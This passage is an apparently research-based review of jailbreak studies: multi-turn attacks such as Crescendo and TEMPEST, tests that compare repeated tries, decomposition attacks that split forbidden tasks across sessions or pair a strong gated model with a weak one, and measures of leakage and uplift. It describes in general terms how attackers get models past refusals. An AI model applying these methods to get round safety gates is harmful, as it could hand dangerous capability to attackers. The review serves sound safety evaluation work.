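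A later comparison did not depend on human skill. Circuit-breaking, which *The Elicitation Game* used to hide abilities, is also a defence against jailbreaks, and it had limited a range of single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. When *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested an automated version of Crescendo on a circuit-broken model, 54.2% of the attacks succeeded. An AI judge decided which attacks succeeded, and it did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

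In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (December 2025), Young tested ten models from eight developers against TEMPEST, an attack that runs several conversations side by side and abandons the ones that are going badly. Young used 100 harmful requests on each model, and 83.9% of the 1,000 tests ended in a jailbreak. Six models gave way on 96% to 100% of the requests, and the other four on 42% to 78%. A model's size did not predict its resistance.

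Many of these jailbreaks needed no real conversation. Mistral Large 3 gave way after an average of one message, and Gemma 3 after 1.1. Such results show that a gate was weak from the start rather than worn down by the conversation. The four more resistant models took about 10 to 23 exchanges on average, but TEMPEST stops each conversation after five, so these figures must be totals across several parallel attempts. Resistance mostly meant that the attack needed more queries. The whole test took 893 for Mistral Large 3 and more than 24,000 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

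Young's success rates may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the results, and was one of the ten targets. On a sample of 500 conversations, an independent classifier matched DeepSeek's judgments 78.8% of the time and labeled fewer answers harmful.

### Cisco's tests

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that models need extra protection. Its tests are still useful because they cover many commercial models and include results that do not fit a simple pattern. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks to 15 closed models. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of these models.

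| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

All three of Amazon's models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, which suggests that conversation does not always weaken a gate. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, did much worse than Gemini 3 Pro against single prompts but better against multi-turn attacks.

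It can happen here because the two tests used different attacks. Cisco's single prompts included many disguised requests, chosen partly because they tended to succeed, while its multi-turn attacks used strategies such as role-play, rephrasing after a refusal and gradual escalation. The difference between the columns therefore reflects both the longer conversations and the different attacks. Cisco also tested the models without the filters that a finished product may add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that such safeguards "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". According to the same article, an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-prompt rates.

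Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco's researchers later obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges by gradually steering the conversation. This shows that the attack can work on leading chatbots, but not how often. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, but that matches the highest figure for all topics in Cisco's May report, so it may not be specific to biological weapons. Obtaining the information also doesn't establish that it would have helped anyone build a weapon.

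### A medical chatbot under pressure

Some tests follow the same conversation from one message to the next. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) took 466 questions that patients might ask and that call for a cautious answer, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. A second AI model played a patient who rejected the first reply and pressed for an answer three more times. The table gives the share of unsafe answers at each turn (one message and its reply).

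| Model and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, follow-ups written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, attacker free to choose tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacker free to choose tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The share of unsafe answers from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 35% to nearly 80%, and almost all of the increase came at the second turn. Two further rounds of pressure added only about one point, so "wearing down" describes this poorly. The pressure didn't have to be clever, since about half of the attacker's second messages only restated the request in general terms.

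Over the whole conversation, however, the attack worked much better when the attacker could choose tactics freely. In a third version, the attacker could reword each follow-up but had to use urgency, false authority and emotional appeals in that order. By the end, 59.7% of answers were unsafe, barely more than with the messages written in advance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at about the same level but moved in the opposite direction. Sheoran and Hao found that it explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth. The growing record of pressure, which accompanied more unsafe answers from the other model, seems to have helped Claude detect the manipulation. Sheoran and Hao suspect that the companies train their models differently, but they could not inspect the training.

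These figures have some weaknesses. The model that played the patient against both chatbots also graded the answers. Many of the unsafe answers were bad medical advice, which is not quite the same as a gated capability. But *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, reports a similar decline, with the median safety score falling from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

### Could the attacker just be trying many times?

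According to *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), multi-turn attacks do about as well as repeated single-turn attempts. If that is right, the conversation itself adds little, and much of its apparent advantage comes from giving the attacker more chances.

Repetition alone can do a great deal. Suppose that a single request gets past the gate 5% of the time and that every try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

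1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A test that allowed one try with a single prompt but 20 tries over a conversation would therefore produce success rates of 5% and 64%, even if the earlier messages had no effect on the model.

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same for every task and every try, which is often untrue in practice. An average of 5% could mean that the attack has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on one task in 20 and never on the others. In the second case, 20 tries succeed on no more tasks than one try does.

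Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo on GPT-4 with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a single message with about 100 examples of a model complying. The many-shot attack succeeded in 37% of runs on average. Ten runs broke 86% of the tasks at least once, compared with the 99% expected if the runs were independent and every task had the same 37% chance. Crescendo succeeded in 56% of runs and broke 98% of the tasks at least once in ten runs. Repetition helped both attacks a lot, though some tasks were harder to break than the average suggests.

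Tries can also affect one another. If the attacker learns from the first ten failures and raises the chance of success per try from 5% to 10% for the next ten, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries rises from 64% to 79%. A refusal that stays in the conversation may make the model more likely to refuse later tries, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A provider may close the account after a few attempts. If the service always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating that prompt 20 times gives the attacker no better chance than trying it once.

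Some experiments suggest that much of these attacks' success comes from searching for a prompt that works. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacking model learned by trial and error how to manipulate another AI agent. Its peak success rate on the hardest tasks was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three. It settled on short messages even though it had room for much longer ones. The attacker had already done its searching in training, so it gained little from a longer conversation.

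Zhang and colleagues tested how the size of the search affected five attacks. They first allowed each attack up to 50 exchanges with the target, then cut the limit to ten and forbade restarts. Three of the attacks lost between 12 and 36 percentage points. Crescendo's results ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5, so its success did not depend on a large budget. But even ten exchanges allow several tries, and the comparison did not include an attacker who only repeated single prompts.

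*MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, found that multi-turn conversations exposed more failures on the first attempt than single prompts that another model had written for the same harmful aims. But it grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which suggests that they had already worked at least once. That would give them an advantage over the single prompts.

The medical results are harder to explain by repetition. They give the share of unsafe answers at each turn, not the share of conversations that had produced one so far. If the chance of an unsafe answer were the same at every turn, GPT-4.1-mini's rate would have stayed near 35%. Instead its rate rose, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell, so something other than luck changed between turns. It could have been the accumulated conversation or the new wording of the request. Sending the later messages in fresh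 sessions would help distinguish the two.

### Replaying the end of a conversation

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested how much of its history a successful multi-turn attack needs. They removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new answers. They then found the shortest run of final messages that got about as far as the original attack, and divided its length by the length of the full attack. If the last two of five messages were enough, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed its whole history.

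The average ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6 for attacks of three or more messages. In a larger run of 1,500 harmful requests, 111 attacks succeeded after five messages, with an average ratio of 0.51. More than half of the two-message attacks worked with the second message alone.

If the last message works by itself, the earlier ones did not make the model more willing to comply, though they may have helped the attacker discover what to ask. But often the last message was not enough and the attack also needed part of the earlier conversation, so neither explanation covers all the cases.

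Old messages can even hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues took attacks that had failed after five messages, went back to the point where each had made the most progress, and continued from there. With XTeaming, this raised the success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points across six models when they kept the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 points when they kept only the part needed to reach it. Both versions restarted from the same point, so the unneeded history seems to have made the models less likely to comply. This fits with Isak and Dressman's finding that separate sessions worked better for the attacker than one conversation.

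A fuller test would give three attackers the same number of queries and the same judge. The first would repeat a single prompt in new sessions, the second would reword it after each refusal but also start a new session each time, and the third would continue in one conversation. The gap between the first two would measure what the attacker gains by learning, and the gap between the last two the effect of the conversation on the model.

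The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. Zhang and colleagues found that one attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three AI judges had to agree that it had worked. Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. A difference of that size between judges could easily hide the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

### Does longer reasoning help a model resist?

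Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. This might help a model detect where a conversation is heading, but it might also give an attacker more text to manipulate.

Two comparisons suggest that reasoning makes models much more resistant to multi-turn attacks. In Young's test, TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 and 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length. In Cisco's test, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%, while the rate for single prompts fell only from 34% to 24%. Moonshot AI released the two Kimi models separately, so differences in training could explain part of the gap between them, although Young treats them as the same system with reasoning on or off.

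Young cites earlier studies with mixed results on whether reasoning makes models safer. In one, large reasoning models were consistently safer with their reasoning switched off. An attack called H-CoT cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% by manipulating the reasoning that a model displays to the user. In another comparison, attacks succeeded on 35% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 39% of requests to its non-reasoning counterpart, a far smaller benefit than Young found.

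Young suggests that the type of attack explains the conflict. Reasoning may help a model recognise ordinary manipulation, but it also gives attackers something new to exploit. Cisco's May 2026 result is consistent with this but does not test it, because Cisco used general conversational strategies rather than attacks on the reasoning itself.

The Wharton experiments don't settle the matter either. All three models in the main study had reasoning switched on, and persuasion still raised compliance by 16 percentage points. In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, which does not reason in this way, the rise was 39 points. The smaller rise in the newer study may have other causes, though, because the earlier study used a different model and easier requests, such as asking it to insult the user. The reasoning models' notes sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

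The 2026 results therefore leave the question open. To answer it, researchers would have to test several models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else, against both general attacks and attacks aimed at the reasoning. They would also have to account for repeated tries. If reasoning halved the success rate of a single try from 10% to 5%, an attacker with 20 independent tries would still get through 64% of the time, down from 88%.

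## How can harmless-looking requests add up to a forbidden result?

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, gets the gated model to answer each one, and combines the answers. The model doesn't have to produce anything forbidden itself, as it would if the attacker wore down a refusal.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to design robots, and a hobbyist wants a two-kilogram robot that can climb a ten-degree ramp. In one session, the hobbyist asks how much torque it takes to move that weight up that slope on wheels with a three-centimetre radius. The answer is about 0.1 newton-metres, ignoring friction. Other sessions cover how much current a motor of that size draws, which battery chemistry can supply the current, and how to calibrate a distance sensor. A physics student or a bicycle mechanic might ask any of these questions. The hobbyist then chooses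 the components and draws up a design that did not appear in any of the sessions.

Splitting a task and combining the answers both take skill. The hobbyist has to know that the torque determines the current and the current determines the battery, and has to notice when an answer does not fit the others. If the chatbot gets the torque wrong, the rest of the design will be wrong too. A program that does this work also needs skill. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested local models that split tasks and combined a stronger model's answers. A larger model solved 8 of 14 tasks, while a smaller one solved 2 of 21.

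### From one person to two models

Glukhov and colleagues called such requests "mosaic prompts" in 2023. They wrote that a person usually supplies the plan, but that the model might also reveal how the pieces fit together. They concluded that no content filter could solve the problem, so providers should treat it as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

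A year later, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used a second model to do the attacker's share of the work. They observed that many forbidden tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but malicious part. A strong gated model will do the hard part, and a weak model with little refusal training will do the malicious part.

In the main test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote an ordinary program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then added it. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded on 43% of 300 test cases. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on 2%, failing mostly because it could not write the program, and Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none because it refused. Claude 3 Opus generated the test cases and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact percentages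 matter less than the size of the increase.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether splitting helps when a single model does both steps. Llama 2 70B rose only from 2% to 3.3%, and Mistral 7B, another weak model, fell from 24% to 17%. Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero because one of the two steps was still malicious. The gain therefore came from pairing models with different strengths. In the robot example, by contrast, every part is harmless, and a person who could combine the answers would need no second model.

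The strong model can also help without producing any piece of the final result. In another test, the weak model invented three harmless tasks that resembled the forbidden one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. Mixtral 8x7B's success rate on hacking scripts rose from 11% to 22% when Claude 3 Opus supplied the solutions. Jones and colleagues did not try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have done better on some tasks. But their attack could still be used against a model that nobody could jailbreak.

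### Measuring what leaks

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition in 2024 with their leakage measure, which tracks the attacker's confidence in the right answer and so can detect leakage without a forbidden output. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged, and applied the same filter to all of the target model's inputs and outputs.

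The attacker was a small language model. It sent several sub-questions to a larger model, extracted a short answer from each reply, and used those answers to write the next round of sub-questions. After the last round, it answered the original question. For comparison, Glukhov and colleagues adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target complies. Each attack used about six exchanges. The table shows the average leakage and, in brackets, the average number of filter flags per attack.

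| Attacking model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 (0.34) | 0.43 (1.15) |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 (0.30) | 0.32 (2.07) |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 (0.03) | 0.28 (0.13) |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.58) |

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in every row and triggered the filter less often, although chance could explain the leakage gap for Mistral 7B in chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because it needs a single reply that passes the filter and settles the question, while decomposition can gain a little from every reply. These scores measure knowledge rather than practical ability, because picking the right option from a list is much easier than carrying out a dangerous procedure.

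A provider could in principle limit leakage directly by withholding some answers at random. Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that does this to keep the expected leakage per answer within a chosen limit, ε. If the answers do not depend on one another in ways that reveal more, *k* questions leak at most *k*ε. For example, if the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 and the provider wants ten questions to leak no more than 1 in total, the limit per answer is 0.1, and the model may give that answer only one time in five. An honest user who asks the same kind of question loses four-fifths of the model's value. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that guarantees such a limit must make some trade-off of this kind.

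The approach comes from research on privacy. Organisations once thought they could publish personal data safely by deleting names, until researchers identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. That led to *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person from a set of published answers. Filtering a model's answers one by one has a similar weakness to deleting names, because someone can combine answers that each look harmless into a forbidden result.

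### The same parts, delivered in three ways

Isak and Dressman's *Magnet* experiment isolated the effect of using separate sessions, which neither of the 2024 studies did. They wrote out the steps of two forbidden tasks, one involving a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures victims to it) and the other an improvised incendiary weapon. They then gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same steps in one prompt, over one conversation, or in separate sessions. They ran each combination of model, task and delivery 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

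In the separate sessions, a new pair of agents handled each step. One played the user and the other played the assistant, which could search the web, save files and send email. When a step needed the output of an earlier one, the program passed on only that output, not the conversation.

Isak and Dressman report average success rates of 18.7% for a single prompt, 26% for a single conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. A simple calculation that treats all the runs as independent gives intervals of about 15–23%, 21–31% and 32–42%, and the first two overlap. The benefit of separate sessions over a single conversation therefore looks better supported than the benefit of a conversation over a single prompt.

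A run counted as a success if its combined output earned at least half of the points on a checklist, which had eight items for one task and six for the other. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, did the scoring. Isak and Dressman chose this threshold because half a kit is more useful to an attacker than nothing. They acknowledge that the threshold and the equal weights are conventions, and that other choices would change the percentages.

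The list is also flawed because two of its eight phishing items are met when certain text is absent, so a run that produces nothing can apparently meet them. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page or an email, yet it met both items in about 22% of its runs. Meeting both gives a run half the points it needs to count as a success.

Splitting a task across separate sessions did not meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Results also depended on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never produced the phishing page or email, but it met individual items on the weapon list in 24% to 43% of runs. The experiment used only two tasks and split each in one way, so it can show that separate sessions sometimes help an attacker, but it cannot rank the models.

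Using separate sessions can also leave the attacker without information that a later step needs. Isak and Dressman sorted the failed runs into refusals and cases where the agents lacked something they needed, usually because an earlier step had gone wrong. As the steps moved into separate sessions, the share of refusals fell, so missing information accounted for more of the remaining failures. A hobbyist would have the same problem if they asked about batteries before getting a reliable figure for the current.

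### When agents do the work

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found much bigger effects in a larger test. It introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents inside a simulated company with databases, code repositories, shared files and a chat service. The tasks included falsifying records and stealing data. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine parts, six on average, and the agent received each part with its conversation history cleared.

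Six of the seven models refused 88% to 96% of the undivided tasks but only 6% to 17% of the divided ones. Their full-success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the undivided tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32%.

In this test, each part changed a file or a database and the next part started from the changed version, so the harm built up inside the company's own systems without anyone having to combine the answers on paper. A defender could at least inspect those systems, whereas a chatbot provider has no access to the hobbyist's notes.

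Kothamasu and colleagues' figures probably differ from Isak and Dressman's because the two studies made different comparisons. Isak and Dressman's single prompt already contained the softened steps, each with an innocent cover story, so their comparison changed only how the steps were delivered. Kothamasu and colleagues compared the softened steps with a plain statement of the harmful goal, so their result combines the effect of splitting a task with the effect of disguising it. Some of their steps also hid a harmful instruction in a file for a later step to use, which goes beyond splitting the task.

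Most of the parts seem to have looked harmless. Three safety classifiers, each shown one part at a time, labelled about 97% of the parts benign. But a six-part task does not meet Sun and colleagues' definition of decomposition if even one part should have triggered a refusal. If 3% of parts were suspicious and spread at random, about one in six of these six-part tasks would contain at least one.

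To check that the tasks required real skill, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the undivided versions to a small Llama model with its refusal training removed. The model refused none of the tasks but did not complete any of them, so an attacker with only that model would have reason to use a stronger one.

### A bound on the combined risk

Liao and colleagues approached the subject mathematically. They asked how the risk from a model's combined answers relates to the data from which the model learned. Suppose that an attacker asks *k* permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers by some fixed method. Let *R* be the probability that the combination is forbidden. Let *R\** be the same probability if the answers came from the *reference distribution*, which is the pattern of answers in the training data that the model learns to imitate. The *excess loss*, Δ, measures how much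 worse the model predicts those answers than a perfect imitator would. If Δ is the same on average for each question, then

|*R* − *R\**| ≤ √(*k*Δ / 2)

The proof has four steps:

1. The excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's answers with the reference answers.
2. Because the sessions are independent, the divergences add up, which gives *k*Δ for *k* answers.
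3. Combining the answers cannot increase the total, since the combination contains no information about their source beyond what the answers already held.
4. A result called Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on how much the probability of any outcome can differ. The limit is the square root of half the divergence.

With five questions and an excess loss of 0.02, the bound is √(5 × 0.02 / 2), or about 0.22. If reference answers would combine into something forbidden 60% of the time, the model's answers must do so between 38% and 82% of the time. Cutting the excess loss to a quarter of that, 0.005, halves the bound to about 0.11 and narrows the range to 49–71%.

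The theorem does not prove that better models are more dangerous. In the example, a model's risk could start at 82% and fall to 71% as the model improved. If the training data lacked the ingredients for a forbidden result, *R\** would be close to zero, and better imitation would lower the model's risk towards zero. Liao and colleagues make the same point when they call their result conditional.

The bound may also be too loose to constrain a real chatbot. The loss is summed over every *token*, or piece of a word, in an answer, so an excess loss of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over 100 tokens. For five such answers, the formula gives a bound of about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this bound rules out nothing.

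Gates loosen the theorem's bound further, because a model that declines a question the training data would answer departs from the reference distribution, which raises its excess loss. The theorem also assumes that the questions are fixed before the first answer arrives, while a real attacker can read each answer before choosing the next question. The theorem explains how a model could pick up a risk scattered through its training data, but nobody could use it to calculate the risk of a particular product.

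### Recovering instructions from scattered facts

Liao and colleagues tested the mechanism on harmless material. They took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to website WikiHow and had a model break each into separate facts. They added the facts, but not the instructions, to ordinary web text and trained small language models of five widths on the mixture. The wider models assigned a higher probability to the instructions, though none of the models had been trained on them. This is roughly what we would expect if a model could combine separate facts about motors and batteries into a robot design.

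A wider model predicts almost any text better, so the test needed a control. The paper describes this control in two different ways. According to the main text, it was a second set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the training data. If so, it is unclear why the first set was easier to recover, by a margin that grew with width. Judging by the appendix, the control models instead learned facts about other instructions and took the same test as the other models. That would be a much better control, because the only difference would be whether a model had seen the relevant facts. Even then, the test involved no attacker and no questions, and a model can assign text a higher probability without producing it.

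### Six hundred forbidden goals

In their other experiment, which used finished models, Liao and colleagues collected 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas such as fraud, privacy and cybersecurity. A version of Qwen2.5-14B without its refusal training split each goal into five questions, reworded them neutrally, and later combined the answers. Eight models each answered the 3,000 questions, and the rest of the setup stayed the same.

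Four AI judges compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the original goal. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, the larger models usually won. The judges also scored each result individually from 0 to 1. The table shows those scores beside the share of questions each model fully or partly refused.

| Model answering the questions | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Mean score |
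|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.960 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

The scores are suspiciously high. Results built from the answers of Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, scored 0.845. Either the judges scored too leniently or the combining model, which is more than 20 times as large, supplied much of the content itself. It was instructed to use only the answers it received, but the experiment didn't test what it would have written without them. Liao and colleagues prefer the pairwise comparisons because so many results received the maximum score.

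The judges often disagreed in those comparisons too. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four picked the same winner for 81% of the goals, but all four agreed on only 21%. Agreement for that pair was barely better than chance. Liao and colleagues would want expert human reviewers before drawing conclusions about real-world harm.

### Why partial refusals leak

GPT-5.2 refused more questions than DeepSeek-Chat (21% against 16%, counting both full and partial refusals) but still gave the attacker the most useful material. DeepSeek-Chat's refusals were mostly complete and left the combining model with nothing to use, while GPT-5.2 typically declined the harmful purpose and then offered help with a legitimate version of the question.

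Suppose the chatbot in the robot example answers, "I can't help with robots, but if you are studying motors in general, the torque depends on the weight, the slope and the size of the wheels." A reader would call this a refusal, and an automated test might too, but the hobbyist now has everything the question was meant to obtain. In one published case, GPT-5.2 declined to help with a false emergency alert and then listed the qualities that make real alerts credible.

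Developers therefore face a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. A refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative is more useful to an honest person than a flat "no", and it does little damage when the forbidden goal depends on one specific answer. But in a decomposition attack, the attacker is collecting partial answers, and the alternative may contain a missing piece. A developer who counted partial refusals as safe would have ranked GPT-5.2 as the most cautious of the eight models.

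The emergency-alert case also shows a weakness in the experiment. The question that GPT-5.2 received still referred to a false alert, so the rewording had not removed the harmful purpose. An ordinary filter on single messages should have caught it. Some of the 21% may be refusals of questions that did not look harmless, so the models might refuse well-disguised questions even less often.

### Are larger models riskier?

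A larger model should give an attacker better answers to harmless questions, and several results fit this. The comparisons within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families are the clearest, since models in one family have similar training. In both families, the larger models refused somewhat more often than the smallest, but their better answers outweighed the refusals. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the strength of both the gated model and the weak one, though Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B when paired with each of the three versions of Claude 3.

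The pattern does not hold across model families. DeepSeek-Chat is far larger than any Qwen3 or Gemma3 model in the test, but it lost to the two larger models of each family in the pairwise comparisons. Liao and colleagues attribute this to its full refusals. A developer's choices about refusal can therefore matter more than size, at least among models that can all answer the questions.

Newer models provide further exceptions. In Isak and Dressman's experiment, GPT-5 mini produced the fake login page in 82% of phishing runs across all three kinds of delivery, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In DecompBench, GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer of the divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

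These two exceptions have different implications for safety. GPT-5.6 Sol's gates are a more likely cause of its near-total failure in the *Magnet* experiment than a lack of skill, since a weaker model managed the same steps. In DecompBench, Kothamasu and colleagues read records of the stronger models' runs and attributed their failures to "overthinking". Across all seven models, between 68% and 97% of the divided tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake, without refusing. Such mistakes offer little lasting protection, because developers will try to fix them for ordinary customers.

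## How much capability does the attacker gain?

An attack that breaks a gate may still gain the attacker nothing, because the answer may be wrong or already available from a search engine or a free model. Attack success rates often measure only whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct or hard to get elsewhere.

### Wrong answers and freely available ones

Errors do the most damage in tasks whose steps depend on one another. In the hobbyist's robot design, for example, a wrong torque figure spoils every later step, though the finished design may still look complete.

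Kaunismaa and colleagues checked whether automated scoring detects mistakes of this kind. They had GPT-4.1 plant realistic errors in good answers to chemistry tasks and rescored them. One common method, which counts the expected technical terms in an answer, lowered the score for only 10.5% of the errors. It also gave expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal a score of about 40%, no higher than it gave Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the same tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers scored 82%, probably because the researchers had drawn the expected terms from models' answers rather than from the journal.

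An attacker gains no capability from a correct answer they could have got elsewhere. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave several models the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests from HarmBench, the public collection that Li and colleagues' red-teamers used. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models scored above 80%, including relatively weak ones. An attacker who extracts the same answers from a gated model could have got them more easily from one of these models.

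Other test questions were hard enough, but the models rarely refused them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, without any attack. Brown and colleagues object on these grounds to Glukhov and colleagues' leakage experiments, which used WMDP questions and relied on an added filter for blocking.

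### Subtracting what the attacker already had

Brown and colleagues measure uplift by subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the attacked model − success rate of a weak unrestricted model

Uplift is the attack's success rate minus the success rate of a weak unrestricted model on the same tasks. The attacker can run the weak model at home, and it answers harmful questions, though not very well. Suppose this model is free and solves 30 of 100 robot design problems, while a gated chatbot under attack solves 45. The attack success rate is 45%, but the uplift is only 15 percentage points.

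The subtraction can also understate what a gated model offers. Brown and colleagues point out that the provider might run a model a hundred times faster than the attacker's own computer could, or connect it to useful tools and private data. A score on a fixed set of questions would not measure the advantage in speed. A weaker model can also help a stronger one if the two have different strengths.

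### Fifty questions out of thousands

To measure uplift, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models could only guess at, safety-trained models would refuse, and strong models could answer if willing. If a weak model could already answer a question, an attack would provide no uplift on it, and if safety-trained models answered it freely, no attack would be needed. If no model could answer it, every attack would look useless.

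They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful and more difficult ones, and then filtered the results.

| Step | Biology questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes new questions | 4,800 |
| Keep those on which DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all give the same answer | 4,042 |
| Keep those that a safety-trained Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Keep those that weak models get wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

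The last step removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. With four options per question, random guessing would have removed about 37%. Small free models therefore had a fair chance of correctly answering most of the questions that Claude refused.

The paper's appendix gives different totals. It describes three rounds with a total of 7,500 candidates, of which 57 passed the filters and 50 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. By either count, about 1% or fewer survived.

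The surviving questions seem to measure ability in biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on other hard biology tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP. Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the uplift was smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

### How the attacks compared

Each attack could send the target model 12 messages per question. In the decomposition attack, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split the question and combined the answers. The table shows the percentage of biology questions that each method answered correctly. The decomposition figures are for an improved version, in which Brown and colleagues first trained the small model to split harmless questions well.

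| Model attacked | Asked directly | Best of three single-message jailbreaks | Crescendo (multi-turn) | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

Decomposition raised the score for GPT-5 from 1.3% to 50.6%, but the attacker's uplift is smaller than this 49-point rise. The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while an attacker who meets a refusal can still guess among the four options and score 25% on average. Measured from there, decomposition gained about 26 points. Brown and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer its own sub-questions, without help from a strong model, and it scored between 28% and 33%. Against that baseline, the uplift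 is about 20 points.

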